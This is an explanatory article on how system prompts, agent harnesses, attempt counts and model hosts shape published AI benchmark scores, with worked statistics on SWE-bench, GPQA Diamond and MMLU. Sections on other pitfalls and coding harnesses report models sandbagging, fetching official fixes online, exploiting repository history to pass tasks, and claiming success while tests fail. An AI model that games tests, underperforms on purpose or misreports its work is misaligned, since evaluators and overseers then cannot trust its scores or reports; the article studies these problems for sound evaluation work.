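# Undisclosed prompt and harness tuning in AI capability and safety evaluations

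## What goes into an evaluation score besides the model

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and researchers, customers and governments use them to compare models, follow progress and judge risks.

A result usually appears as one number beside a model's name, but changing the system prompt or the harness can change that number while the model stays the same. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions placed before the task. A language model only turns an input into an output, so longer tasks also need software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and ends the run. This software is the harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold". Developers tune both the prompt and the harness,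 and often publish the score without describing the tuning.

### One agent task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. An agent (a model together with its harness) receives a code repository and a bug report, and must write a patch that fixes the bug. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 of these tasks through three harnesses of their own and published the settings of each. The simplest harness, called "minimal", and the most elaborate, called "full", differ at nearly every step of a run.

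The harness builder writes the system prompt, which opens the run and typically describes the model's environment and how to format a command. The task text follows, combining the fault report from the benchmark with wording that the harness builder chooses. Whoever runs the test also sets the sampling parameters, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

The model also needs a list of tools, such as commands for reading files, editing them and running tests, and the harness builder chooses which tools to list and how to describe them. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness listed every available tool with a long description, while their full harness showed only the tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions.

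A model can only request a command in text. The harness has to recognise the request, execute it in an isolated copy of the repository and add the output to the model's next input. If a command to run a test file timed out, for example, the minimal harness passed the raw error to the model without retrying. The full harness tried up to three times with growing pauses, and returned any remaining error in a fixed, readable format. It also tidied and checked badly formatted requests, while the minimal one tolerated a single bad request before giving up on it.

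Every exchange lengthens the history, and the harness builder must decide how to handle it. The minimal harness appended each step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The full harness limited the model's input to 32,000 tokens. It summarised older steps and used a keyword search to retrieve the five most relevant. A clue that the model found at step 6 may therefore be in its input word for word at step 40, be included only in a summary, or be missing.

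Someone must also decide when a run should stop. Zhang and colleagues, who both built and evaluated the harnesses, gave all three 50 steps and 120 seconds per step. In the minimal harness's logs, they often found that the agent had produced a plausible repair but then failed because it ran out of steps or lost the relevant part of its history. Their full harness added a brief self-check at each step, refused to submit an empty patch, and could restore an earlier checkpoint when it detected a loop.

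Evaluators have less discretion over grading in SWE-bench Verified, where a patch passes or fails a suite of tests supplied with the benchmark. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark answers or play the part of a user. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, warns that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect. Evaluators also determine which tasks enter the average. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble.

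Some of the variation in scores comes from settings that nobody involved in the evaluation chose. Evaluators often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off below the advertised length. One route to a model did not pass on the setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, so performance was the same at low, medium and high.

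Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, sort the work of a harness into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns raw material such as terminal output or screenshots into something the model can use;
- a context manager, which selects and shortens what enters each input, the system prompt included;
- a control loop, which handles the order of steps, retries and stopping;
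- an action interface, which turns the model's requests into executed commands;
- a store for plans, files, logs and checkpoints;
- a layer for verification and governance, which covers tests, permissions, spending limits and rollback.

The parts depend on one another. For instance, a shorter summary from the context manager saves tokens but can leave out evidence needed for a later check.

### The score as B(M, H, e)

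Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the result of model M in harness H, and object that developers publish B(M, H\*) for a single harness H\* that they do not disclose. Effort deserves a letter of its own, which gives

B(M, H, e)

where H takes in the prompts as well as the software, and e stands for the effort behind the result: tokens spent, attempts allowed, and the time engineers put into tuning.

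The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. Many cyber tests use "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its solve rate is correctly reported as 20% when it gets one attempt, and as about 93% (1 − 0.8¹²) when it gets 12 and only one has to succeed.

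Engineer time is harder for outsiders to see. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR disclosed that its staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and did less tuning for the others, so tuning effort varied within a single set of results.

Changing the harness can also unintentionally change the effort. Under the same step limit, GPT-5.4 used about 19 million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness and about 10 million in their full one.

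Now suppose that one developer reports 64% for model M₁ and another reports 60% for model M₂ on the same benchmark. The difference splits into two parts:

B(M₁, H₁, e₁) − B(M₂, H₂, e₂) = [B(M₁, H₁, e₁) − B(M₂, H₁, e₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁, e₁) − B(M₂, H₂, e₂)]

The first bracket compares the two models under one setup, and the second compares the two setups with one model. Both contain B(M₂, H₁, e₁), the second model's score in the first developer's setup, which usually nobody has measured. If that score would be 58%, the first model is better by 6 points and its setup lowers its score by 2. If it would be 66%, the first model is worse by 2 points and leads only because its setup adds 6. The published figures are consistent with both cases, so naming M alone leaves the score underdetermined. Starace likewise complains that published scores "conflate" what a model can do with what its harness lets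 it do.

Disclosing H₁ and H₂ would not be enough, because the first bracket can itself change with the harness. A model that tends to declare success too early gains more from a harness with self-checks than a cautious model does. The interaction is the part of a score that comes from the pairing of model and harness rather than from either alone. Zhang and colleagues saw it in their grid, where the ranking of three models changed from one harness to another.

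### Elicitation, and how much of it is enough

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, using a harness that guides it through repeated revision, and having several copies of it criticise one another. Further training can also be used for elicitation. The institute cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

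The elicitation gap is the shortfall of a given setup against the best one known for the same model and task:

gap = B(M, H_best, e_best) − B(M, H, e)

The word "known" matters in this definition because people have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release, as *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on how well elicitation techniques work, notes. A gap measured at launch is therefore a minimum. In a report on enhancements made after training, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to the measured level of a dangerous capability to cover later improvements by the developer or by someone who has stolen the model.

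Under-elicitation means testing with so little effort that the score falls well below what the model can do. No sharp line marks where it begins, but METR (2024) offers a practical way to look for it in a set of guidelines for evaluators. They tune the agent on one set of tasks and keep another set, the held-out questions, for the final score. They read the failed runs and sort the causes:

- "Spurious" failures have an easy, general fix. The harness cut off the instructions by mistake, say, or the model submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test.
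- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators may work on these with the tuning set, but must let any that remain in the final test stand.
- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step with care may run out of tokens. Evaluators can treat these in either way.

METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Deciding whether a failure is spurious or real takes considerable judgement. Still, outsiders can check the transcripts to see which failures the evaluators left in place.

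Developers vary in how much they disclose about their elicitation efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies against the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation. Anthropic reported five attempts per question in a virology test, OpenAI 12 attempts per capture-the-flag challenge, and Google DeepMind between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. OpenAI also mentioned custom training, harnesses and prompting but didn't specify which evaluations used them. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

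### Capability tests, behaviour tests and the flattering direction

The capability tests discussed so far measure what a model can do. Behaviour tests, which researchers often call "propensity evaluations", measure what it tends to do, such as whether it lies, refuses or cheats when it has the chance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says the distinction is hard to make precise and uses a working definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. Redwood considers it a messy empirical question whether elicitation is good enough for the bound to hold.

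A behaviour test should measure how a model acts in situations like those of real use, because its rate of lying, for example, depends on the situations it meets. Unlike a capability test, it has no maximum to aim for. If a model declines on ethical grounds to write an attack program, a behaviour test records the refusal as its result. METR's guidelines for capability tests class the same refusal as a spurious failure for the evaluator to remove, because a little extra training would probably remove it anyway.

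The kind of test also determines which way a developer would want the number to move.

| Kind of test | Typical question | Result that flatters the developer | Tuning that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | How many software faults can the model repair? | High score | A harness fitted to the benchmark, many attempts, a large token budget |
| Test of dangerous capability | Can the model break into a network? | Low score | A plain prompt, few tools, few attempts, refusals counted as inability |
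| Behaviour test | How often does the model deceive its user? | Little misconduct | A system prompt that asks for honesty, or situations that offer little temptation |

These incentives prove nothing about any particular developer. An evaluator short of time will under-elicit without any motive to do so, and a company that sells security software may want a high score in the second row. But as the table shows, one rule for all tests would fail, because heavy tuning inflates a comparison of coding ability but is what a careful evaluator ought to do when testing for dangerous skills. METR's guidelines reflect this asymmetry. Evaluators may discard or repeat runs spoiled by spurious failures, but if the total score falls noticeably as a result, METR counts that as evidence of gaming.

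### Other ways a score can mislead

Tuning acts on H and e. Three other problems can produce an equally misleading number, and they need different remedies.

If the training data contained the test's answers, the fault is in the model, and the score will be too high in almost any harness. METR advises developers to filter documents containing the answers out of the training data, and evaluators to look for signs such as long verbatim passages from existing solutions. Tuning a harness on the test questions can have a similar effect without changing the model, because it fits the harness to the answers. Epoch AI warns that customising harnesses for each model carries this risk. The usual sign of such overfitting is a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the held-out questions.

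A model can cheat during the run. An agent with web access may find the original dataset online, or it may exploit a fault in the test environment to get credit for work it has not done. The harness makes this possible by granting access, but changing the amount of elicitation would not fix the problem. Evaluators have to block websites, repair the environment and read transcripts.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest to tell from under-elicitation, because both produce a low score. A sandbagging model withholds a skill it has, whereas under-elicitation means the evaluator has not tried hard enough to bring the skill out. To study sandbagging, *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which elicitation techniques could recover the ability without it. METR worries that developers could train a model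 to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while it keeps most of the underlying skill. An evaluator who runs such a model once, with a plain prompt, will record the low score and have no reason to doubt it.

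## GPQA Diamond and the effect of prompt wording

The harness can do little to change scores on a plain question-and-answer test such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access and about half an hour per question. The model doesn't run commands or manage a long history, so in the formula B(M, H, e), H is only a prompt template, a few sampling settings and some code that finds the chosen letter in the reply.

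### Four wordings of the same questions

Evaluators usually rebuild the benchmark inside a larger software library that runs many models on many benchmarks, instead of using the benchmark's original code. Each library has its own prompt template. Epoch AI compared the templates in four public libraries.

| Library | Wording around the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
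| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line in a fixed format | Varies: one line for older GPT models, a long text for two Claude models, none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Question first, then a request for A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
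| Groq, openbench | Same last-line format as simple-evals, without "think step by step" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. A real effect of two or three points is still possible, but Epoch AI thinks wording now matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks and much more for agents.

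Prompt wording can have large effects on single questions even when it has little effect on the total score. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times under each of four prompts. Switching between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's success rate on one question by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Across all 198 questions, the difference was not significant for GPT-4o. Removing the instruction about answer format lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when a question counted only if all 100 answers were right, but made no significant difference when a simple majority was enough.

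### Developers' scores against independent runs

Epoch AI has also compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with scores from its own runs. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 69.8% and 67%, and for DeepSeek R1 they were 71.5% and 71.7%. None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

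This check could only have caught a large exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Much of that error comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Both sides used the same questions, so the check is even more lenient than it looks. Seven of the eight published figures came from the developers themselves, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating variants of test questions, has lower figures again: 81.9% for GPT-5 and 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google had reported 86.4%. Developers would produce this pattern if they mildly selected for favourable prompts, but also if they knew how to run their own models well.

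One older discrepancy is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI used an empty system prompt and the default temperature, and asked the model to reason step by step. It believes different settings explain the gap, but notes that the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

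### The company that serves the model

For open models, Epoch AI found that the company hosting the model caused the most variation. It kept the prompt fixed, ran several models through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. In addition to the cut-off answers and ignored reasoning-effort setting described earlier, some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. If a request still failed after up to three retries, Epoch AI marked the question wrong. It had to drop some hosts because they allowed too few tokens for gpt-oss 120B, which needs more than 32,000 to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond. Hosts also served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

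Epoch AI counted errors as failures only in this experiment. For its public results, it normally reruns a test until the errors are gone, but an evaluator short on time may not.

Other benchmarks show similar differences. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found accuracies from 41.5% to 51% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on the coding test HumanEval+. The software that runs the model can also affect scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing it shifted one small DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by up to 16.6 points, although the ranking of the models almost always stayed the same.

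Most hosting faults lower a score. A developer testing on its own servers can avoid them, so an honestly reported score may look inflated when an outsider tries to reproduce it on a faulty host.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

A developer can also inflate a score without finding a better prompt. Suppose it tries ten prompts that are all equally good. Under each of them, the model answers every one of the 198 questions correctly with probability 0.75, independently of the other questions and the other runs. The standard error of one run is

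√(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.0308, or about 3.1 percentage points.

The ten scores scatter around 75%. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3.08 points, the best run is therefore expected to score about 4.7 points too high, at almost 80%. The expected excess is 1.7 points with two prompts and 7.7 with 100. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also applies when a developer tests several private variants of a model and publishes the best, and to the top of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified are 0.9 points too high.

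The independence assumption usually overstates the noise. Real models get some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, and those questions add almost no variation between runs. If a model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 10% and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, its expected score is still 75%, but the standard error between runs falls to 1.9 points and the best of ten is expected to be 3 points too high. Averaging 16 independent runs per prompt also reduces the 4.7 points in the first example to 1.2. Setting the temperature to zero is less reliable, since *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores still varied from run to run.

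Averaging over more runs cannot remove all of the bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test. More runs reduce only prediction noise. The large swings on single questions suggest that a prompt may happen to suit these 198 questions and not others like them, and repeating the test will not remove that advantage.

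Scoring the chosen prompt on held-out questions deals with both problems. Those questions played no part in choosing the prompt, so any luck it had on the tuning questions does not carry over, and the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the developer sees a disappointing score and tries another prompt, the held-out questions have become tuning questions. Holding out questions also reduces precision. Under the same assumptions, splitting GPQA Diamond in half would raise the standard error of the final score to 4.4 points.

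Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this bias in practice in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, which used automatic search to find prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. Choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same questions gave results that averaged 1 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Part of that gap arises because the reference value combines prompts differently. The excess was enough to change conclusions. In mathematics with random search, the winning score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for a method that repeatedly split the questions into one set for choosing the prompt and another for scoring it.

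*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, were higher than the median score across plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking". It doesn't require bad intent, since, as the paper points out, a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

### Large format effects in older models

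Wording used to seem far more important. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, varying only separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, without changing the meaning. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, over a larger set of formats. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model did not guarantee a fair comparison.

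Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared rigid scoring rules with a second language model that judged whether an answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.15 when they scored by the probability the model gave each option, and 0.50 when they used the judge. With all seven models and the judge, it was 0.90, partly because that group included stronger models that were easier to tell apart. Individual answers were less stable than the rankings. When people checked one model's answers to 50 of the questions, only 52% of the questions had answers that were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates.

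A mismatch between prompt and scorer can invalidate a result. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small open models to reason before answering, but scored only the first character of each reply. The replies then tended to begin with a word such as "Let" or "First", so average accuracy on a science test fell from about 80% to 14%. Changing only the scorer brought it back to between 76% and 81%. Epoch AI has seen a milder version of this problem on GPQA Diamond, where a few older models score 13% to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they don't put their answers in the required format.

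Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is an example of prompting that changed which company was ahead. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, gives two comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4:

| Prompting on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 samples with step-by-step reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |

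To get the higher Gemini score, Google had the model write 32 chains of reasoning per question. If enough chains agreed, the system used the shared answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without reasoning. Google set the agreement threshold on separate validation questions. The method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's, which is an interaction in the sense defined earlier. Google presented 90.04% as the first result above the human-expert level of 89.8%, a claim that the five-example score would not have supported. But it printed both comparisons in the same table, so readers could see how much the scores depended on the method.

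### What structured prompts add

By November 2025, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues had tested prompt tuning more systematically in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They combined HELM, a benchmark suite that gives every model the same fixed prompt, with DSPy, software that builds and optimises prompts. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini on seven benchmarks. One structured prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two others also used automatic search to pick worked examples, and one of these rewrote the instructions as well. The search used training and validation questions, not the test set.

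Structured prompts raised scores by about 4 points on average, with gains of 5 points for the three models without built-in reasoning and 2 points for o3-mini, which already reasons before it answers. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the models to reason. The average score was 64.6% with HELM's prompt, 64.9% with DSPy's plain template, 68.5% with a request for reasoning added to the template, and 68.6% after automatic optimisation.

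When Aali and colleagues compared each model's best score across five prompting methods, the rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks. This comparison is subject to some winner's curse, because they chose the best method by its score on the test questions. Two of the three changes ended with leads of 2.2 and 0.6 points, within the margins of error. The third change, on GSM8K, is much firmer. GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed near 84%.

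On 446 questions from the wider GPQA collection, o3-mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 0.6 points under HELM's prompt to 4.3 points when each model had its best prompt. Most of o3-mini's improvement, from 57.6% to 66.6%, came from switching to DSPy's plain, unoptimised template, which did not ask for reasoning. An unsuitable fixed prompt can therefore lower even a reasoning model's score by many points.

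## Coding benchmarks and the harness around the agent

The harness does far more in a coding benchmark than in a multiple-choice test, and the reported score gaps between harnesses are larger. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Other published gaps are close to 50 points, while some careful comparisons find almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses people compared and whether they repeated their runs.

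### Published gaps and their sources

Epoch AI's December post refers readers to an earlier review of the benchmark, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). That review appeared in June, before either model was released, so the post is the original source of both figures. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the chart behind the figures, which compares three harnesses with scores from about 55% to 72%.

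Brand and Denain had listed similar gaps for older models. GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% with the Agentless harness. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own tooling. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often could not call their tools, which made the whole attempt fail.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to that harness, the task environments and the token limits, according to the changelog on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI re-ran key models, but the harness may account for only part of the increase because all three changed together. The default graph now leaves out the older results, and anyone who quotes a score copied before February is citing a different test with the same name.

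The widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many models in shared harnesses. Its SWE-bench Verified Mini board uses 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the project's general-purpose harness. In the same two harnesses, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini at high effort scored 50% and 2%.

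Most of these entries rest on a single run. One Claude Opus 4.1 entry has two runs, which scored 54% and 68% with the same setup. Even so, a 34-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. A score of 2% from a model that solves half the tasks elsewhere looks more like a failure of the model and harness to work together than a measure of coding skill. The amount of work also differed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's run cost $506 in SWE-agent and $128 in the general-purpose harness, before any discount for repeated input.

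SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The paper cites a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The 45.9% originally comes from Scale AI's leaderboard, which gives a margin of ±3.6 points.

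The origin of the 55.4% figure is less clear. Future AGI, another vendor, traced three scores above 45.9% for the same model to a comparison that Augment Code published in February 2026. Augment Code ran all three agents itself, ranked its own agent first, and did not state how many attempts it allowed per task. The gap on SWE-bench Pro is better documented for GPT-5.2 Codex, which scored 56.4% in its developer's harness and 41.0% in Scale AI's, according to Morph.

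Entries on Scale AI's "standard" board ran under different conditions. According to the board's footnotes, as Morph reports them, the top three public entries ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, while other entries ran in SWE-agent. Some entries had a limit of 50 turns per task, and the rest had 250.

The choice between these two harnesses also affected how easily a model could cheat. The SWE-bench Pro task containers included each repository's full history, which contained the official fix. SWE-agent left that history out of its file listings, but mini-SWE-agent did not. A user who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent on 100 tasks found that the model exploited the history in 21 of them. The maintainers closed the issue in March 2026, but Scale AI has not said publicly whether its leaderboard runs used the corrected version.

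Developers have also raised scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by changing only the harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% after the software company LangChain changed the prompt and added checks, and a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4 after an automated search for better harness designs. But LangChain's harness, which was tuned for one model, scored lower with another.

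### Three models in three harnesses

Public scores come from teams with different tools and budgets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. To do that, Zhang and colleagues tested three models in each of their three harnesses on the same 100 tasks. The "improved" harness falls between the minimal and full ones described earlier. It shortens the history, shows fewer tools and retries failed commands, but lacks self-checks and checkpoints. Scores are percentages averaged over two runs.

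| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other models. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

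Based on the logs, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improved harness's gain over the minimal one to fewer malformed requests, less repeated exploration and smaller patches that broke fewer existing tests. The next step was the full harness, whose checks caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its patch.

The paper has an equation for splitting the variance of the nine scores into three parts:

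Var(B) = Var(model means) + Var(harness means) + interaction

The variance is 0.56 squared points for the model means (the table's right-hand column) and 16.67 for the harness means (the bottom row). The interaction is what remains of each cell's score after subtracting the overall mean and the two average effects. For instance, GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above the overall mean of 58.1, and the full harness averages 5.1 above it, which predicts a score of about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points. The mean square of the nine interactions is 1.81. The three variances add up to 19.04, of which the harness accounts for about 88% and the model for 3%.

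The paper's headline figure is different. Zhang and colleagues report that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance. To get this, they computed the variance across harnesses for each model separately and averaged the three results, which gave 18.48. They then computed the variance across models for each harness and averaged those, which gave 2.37. Both averages contain the interaction:

18.48 = 16.67 + 1.81

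2.37 = 0.56 + 1.81

Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives 7.8, a ratio that compares how much a score changes when one changes the harness under a given model with how much it changes when one changes the model in a given harness. Dividing 16.67 by 0.56 gives about 30, but this ratio compares only average effects. The paper uses the same symbols for both pairs of quantities, so the difference is easy to miss.

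### Close models and distant harnesses

Neither ratio generalizes well to other models and harnesses, because the study's design largely determined the result. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They built the harnesses to differ sharply in memory, error handling and checking. Leaving out the minimal harness would cut the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7.

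Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and comparable leading models, and they say the 7.8 figure is not universal. But if "comparable" means that the models score about the same, they have come close to assuming that model variance is small. They also concede that they judged comparability from a leaderboard whose scores depend on harnesses.

The differences between models may be mostly noise. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √20, or 4.5 points. Averaging two runs reduces this error a little, but gaps of 2.5 to 5 points could still be due to chance. The average gain of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness is less likely to be noise, since all three models improved.

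Noise is the main reason to doubt the ranking reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine chances for two models to swap places, and Zhang and colleagues count six swaps. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task solved in one of two runs. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved one. In the largest reversal, GLM-5.1 trails Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness but leads it by 5 in the full one.

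The two runs behind each score never differ by more than one point, which is surprisingly close. Other researchers have found that repeating a run changes the outcome of 6% to 8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a larger share of hard ones. If seven of 100 tasks changed at random, two runs would land within a point of each other about 55% of the time, and nine pairs would all do so less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the providers' default settings, which normally leave some randomness, and they call the two runs "final." If they picked these runs from a larger set, the close agreement is a poor guide to how a fresh run would turn out.

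All three harnesses, even the full one, also seem to leave a large elicitation gap. Morph lists a developer-reported 80.2% for Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, almost 20 points above the model's best score in the grid, where the tasks had about the same mix of difficulty. The grid's limits of 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply may explain part of the shortfall. Because of this gap, the experiment is better evidence of how the prototypes compare with one another than of how the tools that programmers use perform.

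### Harnesses that people actually use

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three widely available open-source harnesses. They ran two Chinese models with each harness, once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
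|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Vats and Golev found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points across three harnesses. The 95% interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so a sample of this size can't rule out a large effect. They gave all three nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between harnesses.

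The token counts differ by a factor of about 40, and Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely contributor. With Qwen, Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn and OpenCode's to about 26,000. An agent normally resends its instructions and history at every turn, so 750 is implausibly low. Vats and Golev also cite a Terminal-Bench 2.0 comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness but only 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

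The harnesses failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, without reporting success. OpenHands more often reported a task as finished when the tests still failed, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone choosing a tool might care more about how it fails than about a few points of pass rate.

None of these comparisons shows whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) set out to measure this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They left the harnesses mostly as shipped and did repeated runs of every model. They blocked internet access because, in early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub 71% of the time.

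On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Each harness scored highest with some models, but averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed detectably.

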